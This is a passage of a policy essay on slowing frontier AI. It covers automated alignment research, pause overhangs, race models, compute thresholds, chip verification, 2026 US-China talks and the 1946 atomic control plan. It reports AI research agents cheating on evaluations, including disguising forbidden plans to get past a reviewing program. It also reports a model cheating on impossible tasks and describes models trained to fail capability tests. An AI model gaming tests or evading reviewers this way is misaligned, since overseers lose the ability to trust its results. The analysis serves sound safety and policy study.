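*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study from August, was closer to ordinary safety work. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to defeat safeguards. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general knowledge, mathematics or ability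 to follow instructions. The agents could not simply copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

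The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to do well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a project could afford to try far more ideas with agents.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct the same faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This gives some hope that each generation can help align the next, but the audit covered only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

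Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the program reviewing their proposals would approve it. None of these attempts produced a winning method, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

All these tasks had a score, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the decisive parts of safety research do not have one. Before anyone uses a powerful new model, somebody has to judge what laboratory tests show about its behaviour in the world and combine the evidence into one estimate of the risk. People are bad at both tasks, so an AI trained on human approval to do them learns to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

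Combining the evidence from safety studies is particularly error-prone. Suppose a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten studies each give a result that is three times as likely if it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is safe are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single study, and the odds could be as low as 3 to 1. AI systems that work as researchers are especially likely to share assumptions if they have the same training, and they can produce more studies than anyone has time to check.

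Human scientists make such mistakes too. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because the experiment that exposes it could be the release of a dangerous AI. They also note that current models do worse on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when it was given impossible programming tasks.

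This affects capability research less, because a benchmark usually shows within days whether a new method works. Chen and colleagues expect safety to improve more slowly for the same reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. If a fault appeared only after an AI had worked on its own for three days, testing one idea would take 144 times as long.

Automation by itself will probably speed up capabilities more than safety. MacAskill is right that a late pause would produce much more safety research per month than a pause today, but most of that research would fix faults that people already know how to measure. A project that paused would need its human experts to design new tests and judge the evidence, and the pause would have to last as long as that judging took.

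### When a pause ends

Critics of pauses worry about an *overhang*, a stock of chips and ideas that builds up while developers are barred from using it for training. When the pause ended, developers would use the whole stock at once, and AI would improve suddenly instead of gradually.

The stock could be very large. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the compute available for the largest training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, the rates used earlier, the first model after a three-year pause could use 1,700 to 3,400 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause. This estimate is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips and researchers could not test new methods in large runs. But companies would still need many chips to run their existing models for customers, and could use those chips for training when the pause ended.

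In the earlier model, an overhang can cancel the whole benefit of a pause. Suppose developers stop for a year when C is 2, which adds 3 units of safety knowledge. If capability then jumps straight to 3, researchers lose the year they would have spent studying models between those levels, which would have added 3.5 units. They reach the danger point with 11.5 units, compared with 12 without a pause. If capability instead resumes its old speed after the pause, they reach it with 15.

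A project that controls the restart could therefore make a pause useful rather than harmful. It might limit itself to tripling the effective compute of its models every six months, and only if its safety board approved each step. Working through a 3,000-fold overhang would then take about three and a half years. Separate companies would struggle to do this without a law, because the first to use its full stock of chips would take the lead.

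A selective project that held back AI research agents would face another kind of overhang, because companies outside it would keep improving general models that a little fine-tuning might turn into research agents. To control the restart of research-agent development, the project would also have to limit that fine-tuning.

The project can also control the restart only if it survives. If its members fell out, each might rush to use the chips it had. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project addresses this in *AI 2040*. If the deal broke down, any chips added since it began would be destroyed, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each rival could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could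 destroy them without starting a world war.

This would address the chips but not the ideas. The same plan would have frontier training centres publish their designs and training methods so that everyone could study their safety and check compliance. If the deal failed, every country would already know the best methods, which would make the failure more dangerous. Publishing the methods may still be worthwhile.

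The simplest way to limit the overhang is to keep pauses short. At the same rates, a six-month pause would create less than a fourfold overhang. This also favors pausing late, when a few months are most valuable, although a short pause does not help with research that needs decades.

### What waiting costs

A delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026) considers when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about how long and how well they live. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. People now have 40 years left on average, so on these assumptions even a 97% chance of immediate extinction would be worth accepting if the only alternative were never to build it.

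That comparison leaves out waiting, so Bostrom adds it. Suppose superintelligence would carry a risk p₀ of killing everyone if developers launched it now, and safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

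| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

The optimal delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, and the safety work is soon finished if it improves very fast. Higher initial risk justifies a longer delay.

Bostrom then assumes that safety progress is fastest just after AGI becomes possible, since researchers can study the real system and use its help. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and slower progress after that. In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once AGI is possible. In many of them, people should also reach that point sooner, and he sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MacAskill would similarly accept earlier AGI in return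 for the power to stop. Both positions depend on the assumption that late safety work is far more productive than early work, which Bostrom does not test.

The death rate he uses is also too high, which exaggerates the harm of short delays. A rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% instead raises the best delay in the 50% row from 2.6 years to a little over four.

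The moral assumptions matter even more. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can also be read as the share of people the launch kills. By the same arithmetic, people should accept a plan that is certain to kill 97% of them so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, but hardly anyone would. The paper also gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left this question out for length, but that it matters to the overall answer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

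A rough calculation shows that whether a slower transition to superintelligence is worthwhile depends heavily on how much future generations count. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, stretching the transition from one year to ten, as Larsen suggests, would mean nine more years of deaths, or about 7% of the people now alive. One reader of Soares's post guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Going from one year to ten is 3.3 doublings, which would be worth about 2–3%. By these figures, somebody who counts only living people should reject the delay, while somebody who thinks the future could contain trillions of people should readily accept it. The reader's guess isn't based on data, however, and another reader thought this period might not exist,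 because people may build superintelligence before they understand how it works.

Even people who care about the future need not wait until the risk from AI is tiny before deploying it, because other dangers continue in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that it is rational for selfish developers to accept higher risks. Sharing safety methods with them may therefore not always reduce the danger, because they might use the methods to launch sooner at the risk they already tolerate. A joint project would need to decide how much risk to accept, as well as how to reduce it.

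A joint project would also need some way to stop waiting. Bostrom worries that an international body with wide discretion over timing might postpone superintelligence forever, even apart from how slowly such bodies decide. Leaders who are neither very old nor very ill would always have good reasons to wait a little longer, and by the time age or illness changed their interests, younger leaders would have replaced them.

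He suggests that a project decide when to launch based on test results rather than a date fixed in advance, and keep working until the evidence is good enough. He supposes that a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each test nine times in ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. Such tests would identify a terrible system fairly soon, but a project would need a great many of them to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

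## Whether a joint project could slow developers outside it

A joint project can decide how long its members wait, but developers outside it can keep working. If the project paused for a year and an outsider did not, the main result might be that a less careful developer reached superintelligence first. The project therefore has to give outsiders a reason to slow down, or be able to force them to.

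### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of these incentives in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

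Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is their *enmity* towards the winner. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so a team can easily win by taking more risks.

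Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

s = µ/(en),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

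With two teams and µ = e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If four of the five merged, the risk would fall to 50%. If all five merged, nobody would have a reason to skimp on safety, and the risk in the model would disappear. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and suggest joint projects to reduce enmity.

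Merging can backfire, though, when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then cut corners, because a strong one expects to win anyway. The winner is weak only if every team is weak, which is less likely when there are more teams. For a large enough µ, the chance of disaster is

(en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n).

With µ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 1.3% for five teams and 3.0% for two, so merging five teams into two more than doubles it. With µ = 1 and the same enmity, where a different formula applies, the same merger cuts the risk from 72% to 56%. At that level of enmity, such a merger raises the risk only if the race is already fairly safe. Even then, the result depends on the odd assumption that a merged team is no more capable on average than one of the teams that formed it. A real merger would combine their chips and researchers.

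### When rivals can watch each other

The teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot react to what the others do. They also cannot use a lead to do safety research, because safety in the model only slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that the model also assumes a disaster harms all the competitors equally. A government that expected to survive a disaster better than its rivals would presumably take more risks.

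*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race as if there were no risk, however large the potential catastrophe, because winning brings such a large advantage over coming second. A careful developer also gets little protection from its own caution if a rival can cause the same catastrophe.

Restraint is easier to explain if developers can keep adjusting their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can make safe. The firms race when the risk is low and limit their speed out of pure self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself,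 so the firms may race even though both would prefer to slow down.

Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety can keep up with half of full speed. Pacing gives up half that growth, or 10% a year, so both firms do better by pacing if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. If safety could keep up with 80% of full speed, a risk above 4% a year would be enough. A safety-only project could therefore make pacing more attractive to developers it has no power over. But Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety progress does not rule out racing.

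They also suppose that firms can hide their newest capabilities for a fixed time. The longer that time, the larger the secret lead a cheater can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. With two teams and µ = e = 1, the risk is 50% when teams know no one's capabilities and 67% when they know their own or everyone's. Both results make sense, because a team that learns its rival is close behind will cut corners if this is its only decision, but may hold back if the race continues and it can see its rival holding back too. Governments considering a joint project are much closer to the second situation.

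More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop at a predictable point. If detection is slow, they may race until disaster is certain. Each firm may also doubt that the other is rational enough ever to stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Early stopping works again only when detection becomes fast enough. A weak inspection system could therefore encourage both sides to delay stopping.

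### A coalition without China

A project run by democracies would merge some of the competing teams and leave China outside. Merging four American companies would turn a five-team race into a two-team race, which in the simplest model cuts the risk from 80% to 50%. But that assumes enmity between the teams stays the same after the merger. It might rise, because an American company that loses to another loses money and prestige, while China's leaders might fear losing their independence to a project that the United States and eight of its allies controlled.

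Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know everyone's capabilities, a larger lead and greater enmity could cancel out. The leading team sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity, because the second team then gains too little from cutting corners to try to overtake it. As an invented example, suppose the leading American company is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival and enmity is 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a merger doubles the lead to 0.6 but raises enmity to 1, the new project also chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%. If enmity rises only to 0.75, the chance of disaster halves to 20%.

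MacAskill's plan to fund training runs three or ten times larger than usual would probably increase both the project's lead and its rivals' hostility. The plan is meant to leave time for a pause, but Chinese officials would see the runs long before any pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is against a country's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race too. The argument applies equally to a coalition, unless the coalition can prove that it will use its lead to slow down.

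The coalition's lead would also run out. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety and then pauses. Once the two are level, both pause if safety is not far behind them, but race if it is. On this reasoning, a coalition should use its lead to let safety catch up, not to get so far ahead of safety that neither side has much to gain from waiting.

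### What non-members would be offered

In the race model, MacAskill's offers to countries outside the project would lower e by making the project's success less frightening. His Forethought note divides these countries into those "in good standing" and the rest. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and must not have launched cyber or other attacks on members.

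Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its equity and profits, and permission to trade in products that AI makes possible. The project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give those in good standing a fair share of resources that become valuable. Other countries would get none of this, and members would cut them off from all AI-related trade.

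The trade ban would have some force because the founders MacAskill suggests include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They could agree not to supply countries that are not in good standing. The other founders he suggests are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance for chips, to make it more likely that China will join later.

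The financial offer is small for a large country. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States. China could join and buy more, but only from the 23% that is also open to all other new members, including companies.

Money is also the wrong thing to offer a government that expects an intelligence explosion. MacAskill notes that American leaders would accept much larger sacrifices if they believed one was coming, and the same must be true of Chinese leaders. Such a government would care most about the promise to respect its sovereignty. The draft treaty supports that promise with rules on what the project's AI may value, which should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. But a non-member would have no vote on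 those rules and no way to check whether the project followed them. To convince China that it did, the project would probably have to let Chinese engineers inspect the system, which would make its secrets harder to protect.

A country could also lose its good standing for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Decisions on good standing need two-thirds of the votes, which no country could get without the United States. China might reasonably fear that the United States would withhold its support during a trade dispute, so China would keep its own AI programme in case that happened.

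Giving outsiders access to the models would weaken the project's technical lead. A developer can *distil* a model by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them, which is far cheaper than repeating the original research. The project could watch for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but it would struggle to distinguish a large hospital system from a front for a rival laboratory. If it restricted access enough to prevent copying, the offer of access would be worth less to outsiders.

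MacAskill suggests that the suppliers could also use their power over chips against the United States, by threatening to withhold chips or chip-making machines from an American project that went ahead alone. A group of middle powers that wanted to slow both superpowers would have to rely on a similar threat, since it could hardly outspend them. Threatening an ally that provides one's defence would be dangerous, so the threat would probably work best as an incentive for the United States to join the project.

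### How a compute threshold decays

To stay in good standing, a country would have to keep its training runs below a fixed amount of compute, but that limit would allow more capable models each year as training became more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed Epoch AI's capabilities index, estimated in December 2025 that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model as capable as one of today's would take about one-sixth as much compute after one year and one thirty-sixth as much after two.

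The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It assumes that each chip performs 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that the training run lasts 100 days, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 23,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 5.4 megawatts |
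| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 640 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 110 | 0.15 megawatts |

A training run that fills a large data centre today would fit on 14 eight-chip servers in three years. This estimate may overstate the efficiency gains for small developers, since some of the best new methods help mainly in very large training runs. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, training the model would still take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

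MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP already looks too high, given Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 for most of the 2026 Claude models. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably infer a model's training compute from its abilities. If a foreign company released an excellent model and said it had stayed below the limit, the project could not disprove the claim just by testing the model.

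A fixed limit on the computation used in training runs would still slow outsiders down. Without one, a developer whose algorithms improve sixfold and whose training runs grow fourfold each year increases its effective compute 24-fold. With its runs held at the limit, it gets only the sixfold gain, which on the usual logarithmic scale is 56% of its former speed (log 6 / log 24 ≈ 0.56). The true figure might be lower, because researchers need large experiments to find and test better algorithms. A binding limit might therefore roughly halve the speed of developers who obeyed it, but it would not stop anyone permanently.

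To keep outsiders' capabilities constant, the project would have to cut the limit by five-sixths every year. Outsiders would have little reason to accept that from an organisation that was advancing its own capabilities. They might agree more readily to a timetable set in advance, with a review if efficiency improved faster or slower than expected.

Perhaps the limit should trigger an inspection instead of prohibiting the run. A developer planning a run above 10^25 FLOP, for example, might have to report it and let others test the model. The project could then forbid particular capabilities without guessing how much compute each one takes. But inspectors can only test models they know about, so the project would also have to track the chips.

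### What inspectors could detect

Satellites can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre, and electricity records can confirm roughly how much power it uses. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would need about 230,000 chips of the kind in the table and over 300 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. But many companies legitimately run data centres of that size, and a photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Satellites also can't detect a smaller operation, such as 14 servers in an office basement.

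A chip register would reveal much smaller operations. Since a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and require its owner to report sales, moves and breakdowns. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were there. A computer at a known location can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. If the reply comes back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

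With a register, inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random and can tell what each has been doing, the chance that they find at least one chip used for the run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the run used only 0.1% of the chips, they would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance of finding it.

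Telling what a chip has been doing is the difficult part. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and an inspector who found a snapshot could ask the developer to prove from those records how it trained the model. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips in secret. Shavit wanted the method to keep developers' data and models confidential and to have no effect on home computers.

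He left several technical problems open, including how to make false training records hard to produce. The method also needs chips whose owners cannot change the built-in software, and governments that own the chips would have strong reasons to try. Millions of chips already in use were not designed for the method, so the project would have to depend more on people for those.

On-site inspectors could compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, interview the engineers and check how the chips are connected. The largest training runs need very fast connections between thousands of chips, whereas chips that serve customers can work in small groups. Cutting the fast links between groups would therefore make a large secret run much slower without preventing ordinary use. But long-distance training methods are improving, so the halt treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would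 restrict research on them.

Capability tests would be the most direct way for the project to find out whether a model can automate AI research or help to make a pathogen, but they are also the easiest checks to evade. A developer could hand over a weaker version or train the model to fail. Inspectors could compare the tested model with snapshots from the data centre to confirm they match, and briefly train it themselves to see whether hidden abilities appeared. Such inspections would be reasonable inside an alliance, but a rival government would probably consider them espionage.

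Even together, these methods would miss a better algorithm in somebody's notebook, a few hundred unregistered chips, or a stolen copy of a model that the thief doesn't train further. A permitted data centre full of AI research agents might look like any other busy data centre unless inspectors could read what the agents were working on. Intelligence services and whistleblowers might discover some of this.

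The speed of detection matters as much as its reliability. If inspectors visit twice a year and need two months to resolve a suspicious case, a cheater could work undisturbed for up to eight months, long enough for two 100-day training runs. In an intelligence explosion, that much time might decide the race. Continuous monitoring of registered chips might reduce it to a few weeks, but only if the members had already agreed how to respond to a violation.

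For now, a project could probably detect large training runs by countries that admit inspectors, and would probably notice a huge undeclared data centre being built. It could not reliably hold a hostile and capable country at a fixed level of AI for many years. Verification would be most useful for a delay of a few years during which the outsiders also wanted to avoid a race.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

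Restricting access to advanced AI chips is the most powerful tool for slowing outsiders, and the United States already uses it by itself. Shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is the H200, which is in the second tier of Nvidia's range.

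These limits seem to work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips. That would slow Moonshot, without its agreement, by about as much as the binding compute limit calculated above.

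But export controls do not determine how a developer uses the chips it has. A Chinese company with half as many chips may well use a smaller share of them for safety. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, the United States could no longer slow Chinese developers by restricting exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

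In his November essay, Amodei again calls for the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. This is possible, since rivals often cooperate on one thing and compete on another, but China would have to accept limits on its most capable AI while the United States works to keep it behind. American negotiators avoided the problem in September by leaving chip controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

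Those talks produced a small agreement during Xi's visit to Washington later that month. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls it a channel for "SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, including today's. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

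In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That could be more useful than the incident channel, because shared tests would help each side understand what the other's models can do. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Two days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

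The channel might reduce the danger that one country mistakes a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But it does little to sustain pacing, because a government reports an incident only after the capability already exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on knowing a rival's capabilities before the rival releases them.

At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this a major achievement in an interview in which he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific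 mechanism for doing so (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. It was meant to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. The organization might one day give China a forum for negotiating limits, but the proposal did not include a joint laboratory for frontier models. Xi Jinping again asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

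The United Nations has also kept to discussion and advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which builds AI or inspects AI developers. At the Assembly's meeting the next month, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Trump's speech in Shenzhen, six weeks before that deadline, made such an agreement very unlikely.

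The closest thing to a common limit within the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and six AI companies signed it in late September, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had asked for. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the administration was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

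The Accord matters to the Chinese government mainly as evidence of whether the United States can restrain its own companies. Promises that a company can abandon are weak evidence. A law with audits that foreign experts could examine would be much stronger evidence, and the United States could pass one without first reaching any agreement with China.

None of these arrangements provides for joint AI development or commits a country to slow down. The exchange of testing methods comes closest to a first step, because it could grow into joint research on verification, one of the areas where Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can safely cooperate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but the main unfinished business from Shenzhen is tariffs.

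## What earlier international projects show

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, its government proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. That proposal is the closest precedent for an international AI project. Governments later worked together to promote nuclear power, build a satellite network, and found the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. The question for differential development is whether joint control ever made safe uses of a technology arrive before dangerous ones.

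### The line between safe and dangerous atomic work

In January 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the chairman David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. Seven weeks later, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected a ban enforced only by inspectors. Uranium from the same mine can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. They proposed instead that only an international Atomic Development Authority could own uranium mines. Opening any other mine would then be a "red light", or danger signal, whatever the mine's purpose.

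The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. These problems are getting uranium, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the kind of uranium that can explode), and turning that material into a weapon. The Authority would therefore run all uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, operate large power stations.

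Like MacAskill's plan, this project was selective, but its limits were easier to enforce because they depended mostly on what people had built, while his depend on what an AI model can do. It also reserved a surprising amount of peaceful work for the Authority, which would have kept about half of all atomic power. The safe power stations would have needed fuel that only the dangerous plants could make, and those plants would have generated about as much power as the stations.

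The safe half depended on *denaturing*, mixing the fuel with something that made it useless for bombs but still good for reactors. The consultants knew a country could reverse this, but thought turning one power station's fuel into a few weapons might take two or three years. The public had doubts, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together a group of its scientists to study the question, according to the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

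Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that denaturing is not technically possible in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the main study of what this episode means for AI. Their claim is too sweeping for uranium, since most power stations now run on fuel that cannot explode without further enrichment. It is much closer to true for plutonium, since even ordinary power reactors produce plutonium that a country could use in weapons. Removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model is a similar safeguard and looks weaker still, because it is so easy to reverse in small models.

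Barnard and colleagues warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They wanted the Authority to do its own research partly for this reason, since an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. For example, enrichment plants in 1946 were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but later plants might be smaller and use less.

They were right to worry. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites research by Scott Kemp on gas centrifuges, a later way of enriching uranium. A country with fairly modest skills can build them, they give almost no outward sign of enrichment, and most countries that developed them independently did so undetected. Better methods therefore made enrichment much harder to police, just as better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute threshold. The example also counts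 against creating an AI inspectorate that does no research of its own.

The plan could also have helped other countries get the bomb sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to negotiate might shorten a five-year weapons programme by up to a year. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could manage a programme that fast. The Soviet Union, which had started work during the war, tested a bomb less than three and a half years later.

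### How the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version of the plan in June 1946. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, which might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its resources at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry. This removed the simplest test in the original plan, which treated any uranium mine outside the Authority's control as a warning sign.

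The original plan relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. But it also favoured the United States, which could keep making bombs until an unspecified later stage. A few days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a proposal that would instead have required the United States to give up its advantage first. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

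In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting global interests, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

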